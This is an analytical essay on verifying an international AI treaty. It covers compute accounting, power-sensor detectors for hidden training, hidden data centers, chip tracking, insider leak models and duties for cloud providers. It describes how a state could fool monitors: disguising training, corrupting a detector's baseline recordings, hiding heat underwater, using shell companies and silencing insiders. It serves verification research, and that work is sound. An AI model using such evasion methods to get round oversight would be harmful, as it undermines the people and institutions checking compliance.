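Suppose a state has declared 100,000 chips and the verifier can account for their work to within 3%. The 3% is an assumption, not a measured figure. About 3,000 chips could then be doing something that the declaration does not explain. If each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of it, in a year they perform

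3,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10^25 operations

The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The unexplained capacity at a fully declared and monitored site could therefore train a model with that much computation in about six months. The table shows how the result changes with the error and the number of chips.

| Chips monitored | Accounting error | Chips unexplained | Operations in a year | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
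|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 3% | 3,000 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 9.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 30,000 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.2 months |

With a limit of 10^26 operations, a 3% error might be tolerable at one site but not across a whole country. On the cautious estimate, China will make about 2.5 million AI chips this year. Three percent of that is 75,000 chips, though most are weaker than the chip in this example.

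Accuracy to within 3% would also be hard to achieve. If the verifier assumes that the best operators reach 40% of peak speed and this one reaches 41.2%, the operator can finish its declared work early and have almost 3% of its chip-hours left over. Meta noticed that its Llama 3 training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day because of temperature. Random errors in individual sensors would mostly cancel out over 100,000 chips, but a wrong assumption about efficiency affects every chip in the same direction.

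In a study by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), power readings set a much tighter limit on hidden computing when the verifier could re-run the declared work. Even so, Baker and colleagues expect sensors and taps to be most useful early in an agreement. As developers find ways to train the same model with fewer operations, the same 3% of hidden computing will be enough to train a more capable one.

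### A sensor that recognizes declared work

A verifier could reduce the unexplained share by checking how a chip's power use changes from moment to moment. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on a single Nvidia H200. A sensor clamped to the chip's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, ran a small language model, trained it or did other work. Kimpson then fitted a detector only to the declared activities, idling and running the model, so that it treated anything unlike them as suspicious.

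The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Earlier detectors learned from examples of AI training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) reached 97% accuracy and Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98%, but that detection fell as low as 43% for one disguise that was not in the examples. Kimpson's recordings did not include that kind of disguise, so the new method may not do better against it.

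The detector learns what declared work looks like from recordings, which have to be made on the operator's own chip while it runs the operator's software. If the chip also does some training during the recording, the detector may learn to accept training as normal. It can then miss hidden training, with no alarm to reveal the fault. Kimpson concludes that "a quiet monitor is no evidence of a working one". A clean report from a provider under a secrecy order has the same problem.

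The verifier therefore has to witness the recordings and spread them over several days. It also has to run known training occasionally to test whether the alarm goes off, though a faulty detector can sometimes pass.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is manageable for one chip, but at the same rate, sensors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors clearly could not investigate each one, though a verifier could look for alarms on many chips at once. The true rate is also uncertain, because a single false alarm is very weak evidence of it. Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may be an innocent mistake.

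Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and ran on one chip. Leading models are vastly larger and train on tens of thousands of chips. An operator that serves many models to many customers would have far more kinds of work to declare and record. Kimpson also did not test the detector against an operator that studied it and adapted, as a well-funded state surely would.

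### If the state controls the chip vendor too

The table shows where each layer depends on somebody the verifier may not trust.

| Device | Who designs it? | Who makes it? | Who holds the keys? | Who has it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | The chip vendor | The vendor's suppliers | The vendor, unless the verifier takes over | The operator |
| Network taps | Both sides together | A supplier that the verifier trusts, with checks by the host state | The operator, for encrypted traffic | The operator, under seals and cameras |
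| Power sensors | Both sides together | A supplier that the verifier trusts, with checks by the host state | Perhaps nobody, if inspectors read the sensors on site | The operator, under seals and cameras |
| Trusted cluster | The verifier chooses the machines | Suppliers that the verifier trusts | The host state, for its own data | Both: the verifier runs the machines and the host state guards the exits |

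If the violating state can compel the vendor, the verifier cannot rely on a chip's certificates alone. It could take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and compare the images with the vendor's design. Chip companies already use such methods to find manufacturing faults. But the vendor would have to disclose its design, and experts would have to establish that the design itself contains no hidden weakness. Ilhan and colleagues (2026), cited by Cankaya and colleagues, reviewed methods for checking how chips are designed and made, and concluded that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

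Taps and sensors still work if the chips misreport their activity, because they observe the chips from outside. But to calculate how much work a chip could have done, the verifier needs to know its true peak speed, and the vendor's figure may be false. The verifier can check that figure by comparing the chip with chip models it knows or by examining its circuits.

The verifier may also need chips of the same type to repeat the declared work, and those chips could contain the same hidden weakness. The verifier could ask the operator to convert its program for another supplier's chips. It could also simulate the original chip in software, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing, so it would work only for tiny samples.

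The host state may fear that the monitoring devices will be used to spy on it, and the verifier may fear that the host state has altered them. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published designs, which experts from each side examine beforehand. The host state can then take some devices apart to look for additions, and the verifier can inspect others for tampering.

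Random inspection works well against large-scale tampering. If a state had altered the sensors on 3,000 of 100,000 chips, inspectors who examined 100 sensors at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered sensor. If it had altered only 300, they would need to examine about 1,000 for the same chance. The inspectors have to choose the sample themselves and be able to recognize tampering. A larger sample does not help if every device has the same flaw and nobody knows what it looks like.

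Seals, special enclosures and cameras can show that someone has opened a device, but they do not stop anyone from opening it. They can also fail, as the caps on doping sample bottles did at the 2014 Sochi Olympics. Hostile experts would need to spend years trying to break a seal before anyone relied on it for an AI agreement.

Scher and Thiergart discuss a stronger version, in which a secure processor sits next to the AI chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tries to break in. Researchers call such devices flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. They would reduce the advantage a state gets from possessing the chips. But a government that already suspects foreign chips of containing a kill switch would probably object to a device that can destroy them.

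These checks do not stop the host state from turning inspectors away, so the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires the operator to switch off chips if the verifier cannot be sure that they are not in forbidden use. Inspectors or approved devices must then keep confirming that the chips are off. A state that stayed within these rules would gain nothing by making its sensors hard to read. It could still expel the inspectors and switch the chips back on, but the other parties would know at once.

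### What exists in late 2026

Physical inspection is the method closest to being ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable" but warns that it is labor-intensive and cannot be continuous. Inspectors could already count chips, install cameras and check that equipment is switched off. The same survey cites a scale of AI audits by Brundage and colleagues, who consider the highest level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, much of which a verifier would need against a hostile state.

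Confidential Computing is available on commercial chips. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Because the partners were cooperating, the pilot did little to test whether the chips would withstand tampering by a state that owned them. Baker and colleagues expect current versions of Confidential Computing to be hackable.

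Power sensing has reached laboratory tests on single chips, as Kimpson's experiment shows. Cankaya and colleagues had not yet built their network device in hardware when they published its design in 2026. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that trusted clusters, tamper-proof server enclosures and suitable taps still had to be developed or built. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They expected that most other methods would also need years of research.

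Little money has gone into hardware mechanisms for these checks compared with what a state might spend to defeat them. Baker and colleagues report grants of $4.1 million for research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) in 2024, and funders announced another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. Scher and Thiergart imagine an opponent with billions of dollars to spend.

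The number of devices would itself be a challenge. The IAEA monitors nuclear sites around the world with more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. With one sensor per chip, a single data center with 100,000 chips would need over 50 times as many devices. Using one sensor per rack of 72 chips would reduce the number to about 1,400 but increase the accounting error.

An agreement that took effect soon would therefore have to rely mostly on inspectors, cameras and slow connections between groups of chips, and on switching chips off where those were not enough. Scher and Thiergart point out that access to data centers can often make up for missing technology. That access would not help at sites inspectors don't know about, and better checks at declared data centers would give a cheating state more reason to build an undeclared one.

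## How could a hidden state project be found?

A state that expects inspectors at its declared data centers can put a forbidden project somewhere else. Other governments then have to find the building, notice that chips are missing from the records, or hear about the project from someone who knows about it. They can do some of this without the state's permission, for example by using their own satellites and other remote monitoring tools, which arms-control treaties call "national technical means."

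*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, to include customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. It also gives one way a state could evade each method. The table combines the paper's comparison with points from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which examines how small a data center must be to escape detection.

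| Source of evidence | What it can show | How a state can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Buildings, cooling equipment, construction work | Build underground or inside a factory; release the heat into a large body of water |
| Electricity data | A large, steady load | Build at a power plant or generate power on site |
| Customs and sales records | Chips and parts that crossed a border | Make the chips at home or use old ones |
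| Financial records | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Intercepted communications | Data leaving the site; what staff tell each other | Disconnect the site from outside networks |
| Insiders | What the site is for | Keep the staff small and secretive |

### What satellites can see

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as features that distinguish an AI data center in satellite images. A series of images also shows when builders cleared the land, put on the roofs and finished the site.

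A data center's cooling equipment is more revealing than its building. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and fits into roughly 2,000 square meters, but needs cooling towers or large chillers that are rare on buildings of that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

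Koopmanschap and Barten take their 10 MW limit from a test by Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program that recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample of images but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

A cluster of 38,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, would draw roughly 40 to 60 MW, well above that limit. But Epoch AI warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that open sources may miss many data centers below 100 MW. Recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than knowing where in a country to look. Epoch AI often starts from news, rumors or building permits, which a secret state project would try to avoid producing.

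The state could also spread its chips over eight sites of about 5,000 each. Each site would draw around 5 MW, half of what Clymer's program could reliably recognize. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* nevertheless concludes that a combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely" that such an operation would stay secret. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, is defending its own proposed treaty in the paper. Its argument is plausible to the extent that eight sites need more deliveries, network links and staff than one, but "highly unlikely" is a judgment that nobody has tested against a state.

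### Hiding a data center on purpose

Clymer's limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger would be hard to conceal.

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising, because computing hardware gives off heat that is hard to mask. But they note that a state could pump the heat into a large body of water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme version of this, with 100,000 H100s in pods on the seabed. The pods would release up to 200 MW of heat. If the current moved faster than about 0.17 meters per second, as coastal currents usually do, the water at the surface would warm by less than 0.3°C. That is within natural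 variation, so a thermal satellite would probably miss it.

Microphones might work slightly better, because the pods' transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz. But the microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers of the pods, usually inside the state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at these frequencies.

The state would have more trouble hiding the construction work. About 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables this project would need. Governments can follow these ships through their transponders, and radar satellites can help find ships that switch theirs off. Keeping the chips running would also require a great deal of spare equipment or frequent visits by ship. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. At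 the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have an interruption about every half hour.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would do better to build underground or in an ordinary industrial building. It could pass off the excavation as mining. An industrial building would need even less explanation, because trucks and workers come and go there anyway.

Satellites are most useful during construction, so a state could make detection harder by finishing the site before an agreement took effect. Analysts could then search archived images, but they would be looking for a building that nobody had reason to suspect when the images were taken.

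### Electricity, purchases and signals

AI data centers use a lot of electricity steadily, day and night. So do aluminum smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some of which can draw up to 500 MW. A utility would notice a new 40 MW customer but could not tell from the load that the customer was training AI.

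Foreign governments would also have to get the utility's data, by agreement or by espionage. If the state generates its own power on site, there may be no such records. Wasil and colleagues describe energy monitoring as plausible in theory but unproven in practice.

Purchase records could also help reveal a hidden project. Data centers need many specialized components besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' public statements and confidential documents to look for hidden sites. Auditors could also check whether an organization's spending makes sense. For example, an AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather forecasts would be worth a closer look. Records of domestic purchases are less reliable because the state can order its suppliers and banks to keep quiet, as it can with cloud providers. Foreign sellers' records are harder for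 the state to alter, though the buyer named in them may be a shell company.

Signals intelligence can't easily identify training from a site's internet traffic, because the heavy traffic runs between chips inside the building and an operator can cut the connections to the outside. Intercepted messages between managers, builders or officials may reveal more. Vibration sensors might help with an underground site, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

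Combining these sources should help, since a disguised building may still draw a suspicious amount of power. But one good hiding place can make several of them fail at once. An old smelter with its own power station, for example, would give an innocent explanation for the building, the heat and the electricity use.

There are few published estimates of how likely others would be to detect a covert data center, or how quickly they would do so. Koopmanschap and Barten give the sizes at which their methods begin to fail, but not a yearly probability of detection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms, including some against covert projects, and ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. A negotiator who wanted a number would have to rely on the private judgment of intelligence agencies, which know their own capabilities but have reason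 not to disclose them.

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for secret data centers. The chips come from a narrow supply chain, and a state that splits a project over many buildings still needs about as many of them. The calculation resembles the one that nuclear inspectors make for plutonium:

chips unaccounted for = chips made or imported − chips exported or destroyed − chips found at declared sites

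Suppose a country has 2 million AI chips and the records account for all but 2% of them, or 40,000 chips. Baker and colleagues call AI work "large-scale" if it uses thousands of chips for several months, so this gap is far above their threshold. If the missing chips were H100s working at 34% of their peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 86 days. To reduce the gap to 5,000 chips, the records would have to account for all but 0.25% of the total.

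Most of the 40,000 missing chips might have an innocent explanation. Chips break, sit in warehouses or get recorded incorrectly. A state could exploit this by exaggerating its losses. If 3% of chips failed each year, it could write off 60,000 annually and hide working chips among them. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, so a verifier could ask to see the broken ones too.

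Sampling works well against false entries. Suppose the state has moved 40,000 chips to a secret site but still lists them at declared sites. If inspectors pick 150 chips at random from the list of 2 million and ask to see each one, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. They can't pick chips that were never on the list, so they also need a reliable figure for how many were made.

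The public figures are still far from that standard. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China without further detail, and smaller or unknown owners held the rest. It could match only 15% of all the chips to particular data centers, although it was looking only for large ones.

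Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit seems too low for a state project, because a government could also take chips from a company it controls. Investigators would know who owned those chips but not where they were.

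### When the state makes its own chips

Customs data can show how many chips a country imported, but not how many it made. Wasil and colleagues therefore expect them to be less useful against countries with advanced chip industries. Chinese factories will make about 2.5 million AI chips this year by the cautious estimate, and most of those will never go through foreign customs.

Inspectors could visit the factories. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the floor area and the number of lithography machines, which print the circuits onto silicon, would give an upper limit on output. But the number of usable chips also depends on the yield, meaning the share that work. Suppose a state declares 2.5 million working chips at a yield of 60%, while the true yield is 63%. It then has 125,000 more working chips than it declared, made on the same machines in the same buildings. To catch this, inspectors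 would have to watch the chips being tested or packaged and count the rejects.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about tracking new chips. They point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. They also doubt that anyone could run a secret factory for leading AI chips today. But they acknowledge that their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement. Taiwan's records would do little to show how many chips a factory in Shanghai had made.

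Even perfect records of new production would leave out older chips. A state could set some aside before the agreement began and never declare them, which is why the opening inventory matters.

### Could the people who know report it?

A large project also needs many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper, 529 in Meta's Llama 3 paper and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's Gemini paper. These lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers.

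The laws that forbid a provider to disclose a secret project also bind its employees, so an engineer in China, or one with a security clearance in the United States, could go to prison for telling a foreign inspector about it. The employee may also have no safe way to contact the inspector, since the state can monitor phones, block websites and restrict travel.

Wasil and colleagues suggest paying for verified information. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. Three people shared $83 million after Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' money. But those whistleblowers reported to their own government. If an engineer with a security clearance took money from a foreign body, the host state would see them as a spy, and a court might well agree.

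Baker and colleagues propose a program that the host state would accept as part of the agreement. Employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had declared, because an engineer may know that a building has 20,000 chips without knowing that the employer declared 12,000. Staff would also regularly meet the verifier in person, so that the state could not silence them by cutting off a hotline. If everyone has to attend, attendance alone does not mark anyone as an informer. The program could add anonymous reports and rewards, and encourage professional norms in favor of reporting.

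Interviews could also catch people who don't intend to reveal anything. If the verifier separately asks twenty engineers what a group of machines did in March, they can lie consistently only if they have agreed on a story and remember it. To protect other secrets, the two sides would agree in advance on a narrow range of questions. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

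All of this depends on how many people are involved in the violation and how loyal they are. A state can use a small group that it has vetted and keeps under surveillance. It can also prepare its staff for interviews, or send managers to every meeting even if the rules forbid it.

The verifier cannot interview staff at a site it has not found, so it has to question people who might see part of the project from outside, such as workers at chip factories or engineers at declared data centers whose machines have been taken away. Koopmanschap and Barten also list monitoring where AI researchers work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb.

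### How likely is a leak?

A simple model shows how much the number of insiders matters. If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of telling the verifier in a given year, and they decide independently, then

chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose *p* is 0.2%, or one person in 500 per year. With 500 insiders, the chance of a leak within a year is 63%. With 50, it is under 10%. The table adds other periods and the number of people OpenAI listed for GPT-4. The last column assumes that vetting reduces *p* to a tenth. All the values of *p* are assumptions.

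| Insiders | 90 days, *p* = 0.2% a year | One year, *p* = 0.2% | Three years, *p* = 0.2% a year | One year, *p* = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 10% | 26% | 1% |
| 287 | 13% | 44% | 82% | 6% |
| 500 | 22% | 63% | 95% | 10% |
| 1,254 | 46% | 92% | almost 100% | 22% |

A verifier has longer than the training run to find a hidden project. The training may take only 90 days, but the state also has to spend years building the site and collecting the chips, and people know about the project during those years too.

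The number in the first column should include only people who know enough to report a violation. Someone who installs chillers in a factory may not know what the chillers will cool. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Even so, at least two physicists at its Los Alamos laboratory, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed secrets about the bomb to the Soviet Union despite the project's vetting, and the American public knew nothing of the leak.

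Vetting lowers *p*, the chance that any one insider talks, because a state will choose people who believe in the project or have families it can threaten. If vetting cuts *p* by a factor of ten, a project with 500 vetted insiders is about as likely to leak as one with 50 unvetted insiders.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because colleagues share the same security officers, political loyalties and fear of prison. Suppose the staff are equally likely to be completely loyal, with *p* at zero, or discontented, with *p* at 0.4%. The average is still 0.2%, but the chance that at least one of 500 people leaks within a year falls from 63% to 43%. An arrest could frighten everyone into silence, while a scandal could lead several people to talk in the same week. A second leak is much less useful to the verifier than the first, so this clustering usually helps the state.

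AI may reduce the number of insiders. Baker and colleagues expect that a project will need fewer human engineers as AI systems take over more of the work, though it would probably still need managers and people to build and maintain the site. They mention training these systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. A state could remove that behavior, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

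### Using intelligence that nobody else may see

Intelligence agencies can look for informers without waiting for an official program. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies, and they would also leave most spying on AI projects to those agencies. National agencies have decades of experience, and few governments would want to authorize an international body to spy on them.

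Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on rivals to watch each other. Baker and colleagues reason that a third country might trust the United States to check on China, because American interests depend on it, and trust China to check on the United States for the same reason. But the third country could not verify an accusation from either government, and the accuser might gain by exaggerating. Wasil and colleagues make the related objection that intelligence is a poor basis for open discussion between governments because its source is often classified.

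An intelligence agency that won't reveal its source can still tell inspectors where to look, as happened in Iraq in 1991. The inspectors can then collect their own evidence and show it to everyone. The agency can also look for the suspected site in commercial satellite images and publish those, without disclosing that an engineer or an intercepted call led it there. The host state may still work out the source, especially if only a few people knew the location.

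This method needs a right to visit undeclared places at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, called a challenge inspection. The convention took effect in 1997, and no member requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. A request implies an accusation, which is politically risky even when an agreement allows it, and the accuser may be wrong.

In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. An important source for this claim was an Iraqi defector who later admitted that he had invented it. Insiders can therefore mislead a verifier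 too, and a state might send fake insiders to embarrass the verifier.

Searching a whole country makes false accusations more likely. Suppose that one of 10,000 large industrial buildings hides a cluster, and that analysts using satellite images flag a real cluster 90% of the time and an innocent building 1% of the time. They would flag about 100 innocent buildings, so a flagged building would have less than a 1% chance of hiding the cluster. If electricity data were equally accurate and their errors were independent of those in the image analysis, a building flagged by both would have a 45% chance. If a third such source also flagged the building, the chance would rise to almost 99%.

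Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier respond to ambiguous evidence in steps. It could ask for an explanation, open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks at the suspected site, call for a temporary shutdown of some computing clusters or impose partial penalties. Starting with a question protects an innocent state from a public accusation, but it also warns a guilty state, which could then start moving its machines. Moving a cluster of 38,000 H100s would mean transporting about 4,750 eight-chip servers, so the verifier would want satellite surveillance of the roads in place before it asked.

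## What is screening still good for?

Many possible violators of an AI agreement have no government behind them. A company might train a larger model than its license allows, or rent chips abroad because its own country forbids the work. The host state generally wants to catch such customers and has no reason to silence the provider. Rival governments want to catch them too. The United States, for example, would want to know if a Chinese company were training a forbidden model on a cloud in Malaysia, even if American agencies were secretly breaking the agreement themselves.

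Screening also helps against countries that never sign an agreement. MIRI argues that a halt on superintelligence could work without every country joining, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter and detect development elsewhere. The coalition could detect this development through its cloud providers only if it knew who was renting from them.

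The number of private companies able to break an agreement will probably grow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 38,000 chips today would need about 1,400 in three years. Many more companies could afford that many chips. Satellites would probably miss a site of that size, but a cloud provider renting out the chips would still see the rental in its billing records.

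### Records that somebody else can check

A provider's records are more useful if inspectors can compare them with a physical measurement. Suppose a data center has 50,000 H100s and its records for March show that customers rented 30,000 of them while the rest stood idle. At about one megawatt per thousand working chips, the site should have drawn somewhat more than 30 MW. If an independent meter shows close to 50 MW all month, inspectors know from the mismatch which building and month to ask about, whereas the meter reading alone would show only that the data center was busy.

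Malaysia may soon collect figures suited to such comparisons. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The United States requires monthly reports on chips shipped to American-owned sites in Malaysia. To hide chips at one of these sites, a cheat would have to make the Malaysian and American figures agree, and neither government controls both sets. In Virginia or Hangzhou, one government could influence nearly all the records, so the verifier would need its own meter.

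Lenders also hold useful records, which a provider cannot easily alter even if it alters its own. Bloomberg found the Blackwell hardware in Shanghai through loan documents. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies that finance, own, operate or supply data centers abroad to check for customers from restricted countries.

Baker and colleagues also give customer screening a small role in technical verification. To check that a cloud ran the models it declared, a verifier may need to repeat some of its users' requests, so somebody has to store those requests. To protect privacy, they suggest exempting customers with little data. A cheating operator could then invent thousands of small customers, so the verifier would check the identities of a random sample. Official registries that the host state controls would not be enough for this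 identity check.

### More people to silence

Baker and colleagues list finance, procurement and legal staff among the people who might know about a hidden data center, along with its engineers and builders. Screening can add account managers and compliance officers to that group. Suppose 50 people know about a project and each has a 0.2% chance per year of telling the verifier. If the state also has to involve 30 people who keep customer records, the chance of a leak within a year rises from just under 10% to about 15%, provided they all decide independently. Employees who keep customer records would also have documents to show, which makes their accounts easier to check.

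The state can avoid most of this increase by putting the work under a classified contract that the compliance staff never see. Requiring providers to account for every chip in the building, whoever uses it, would make that harder, because somebody would have to omit thousands of chips from the count or invent a customer for them.

### Does silence suggest complicity?

If inspectors or intelligence agencies discover a forbidden project that the provider never reported, they still have to decide whether to blame the customer, the provider or the government. Baker and colleagues would use the reporting duty to settle this, since a provider or host government should have noticed the violation first. Suspicion falls on the party that the provider or government reported, or on the provider or government itself if it stayed silent.

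The strength of this inference depends on how often an honest provider would also stay silent. The table assumes that the state succeeds in silencing its provider 90% of the time and that the provider otherwise screens normally. Both the 90% figure and the share of violations that providers fail to notice are illustrative.

| Chance that the state is behind the project, before considering the provider's silence | Afterwards, if providers miss 30% of violations | Afterwards, if providers miss 5% |
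|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 82% |
| 50% | 76% | 95% |
| 80% | 93% | 99% |

With a 30% miss rate, a provider's failure to report a customer is useful evidence but a poor basis for sanctions, because negligence is too often the explanation. A provider that has to report only suspicious customers can say it believed a customer who claimed to be designing drugs. Negotiators could remove much of this excuse by requiring providers to report every customer that rents more than a certain number of chips. Even a provider that misjudged how 38,000 chips were being used would almost certainly know it had rented them out.

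The table doesn't account for private customers paying providers to stay silent. If one in ten providers accepted, the 95% in the middle row would fall to about 86%.

A provider under a secrecy order is just as silent as one that colludes willingly. This may not matter much for the agreement, because the state is responsible in either case, but it matters a great deal if the penalty falls on the provider.

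Planted evidence is a harder problem when the reporting threshold is low. The MIRI draft requires a report before any training run of more than 10^22 operations, and calculates that 16 H100s could perform that many in 7.3 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental would cost about $5,600. A rival could set up a front company, run the job on another country's cloud and tip off the verifier, and the provider would look complicit for having missed it. Planting a frontier training run would cost well over $100 million, so a provider's failure to report a large run is better evidence of complicity than failure to report a small one.

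A cheating state could also exploit the benefit of the doubt that comes with a report. If it learned that inspectors were close, it could tell the provider to report the front company and blame everything on the customer. The verifier should therefore give little credit for a report made after an investigation has begun.

If the host government itself reports nothing, that is even harder to interpret. A government that already monitors its data centers closely would probably notice a large violation, but one whose regulator has a dozen employees might not. The verifier would need to know what each government could reasonably have detected before treating its silence as evidence of guilt.

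### How published drafts divide the duties

The most detailed published draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, puts the duties on states. It has fifteen articles, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Each member promises not to conduct training runs above 10^24 operations or "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. It must also report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, including those of private companies, to the treaty's technical body. If it discovers an unauthorized run, it must report and stop it.

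Companies may keep their data centers, but within 120 days the state must bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility. It must then send the technical body an updated register at least every 90 days. The draft lets each state choose its domestic methods, and its commentary suggests requiring cluster owners to report, using chip distributors' sales records and interviewing technicians. Companies' duties would therefore come from national law, and a company that broke them would answer to its own government.

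Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and approve a training run in writing, and either side can refuse. A provider's customer file would add little to that check. For undeclared chips, the draft states that a domestic search may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines it, so it also relies on intelligence gathering and challenge inspections.

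Other drafts also start with states. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) binds "States Parties" and aims to make advanced hardware easier to monitor. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is presented as an illustration, and its writers say they are not well versed in international law.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes an international project with a monopoly on developing human-level AI. The proposal draws heavily on Intelsat, the satellite organization that governments founded in 1964. Intelsat had one agreement for governments and another that telecommunications companies could sign if their governments designated them. An AI agreement could use the same structure to bind cloud providers directly, although a provider's government could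 still order the provider to break the agreement.

Governments are not close to signing any of these. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In November Trump and Xi did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

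### Treaty clauses for providers that must obey

Negotiators could still write clauses for providers that cannot refuse their government. Some of these clauses would make a state's cheating easier to prove, though none would stop a state determined to cheat.

Providers could send their reports straight to the verifier, with a copy to the national regulator, so the regulator could not delete an entry unnoticed. If providers also sent a hash of their full billing records every month, they could not alter those records later without creating a mismatch. A state would then have to decide what to falsify before it knew what inspectors would ask for. But a provider under orders can falsify the original report, as the Moscow laboratory did when it entered hundreds of false results directly into WADA's database.

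Direct reporting would also require changes to national law. China would have to approve a fixed set of data in advance and give up its right under the Data Security Law to review each release. The United States would need an exception to its secrecy rules so that reports could cover classified contracts, at least the number of chips involved. Without that exception, an otherwise accurate report could omit the largest government customers.

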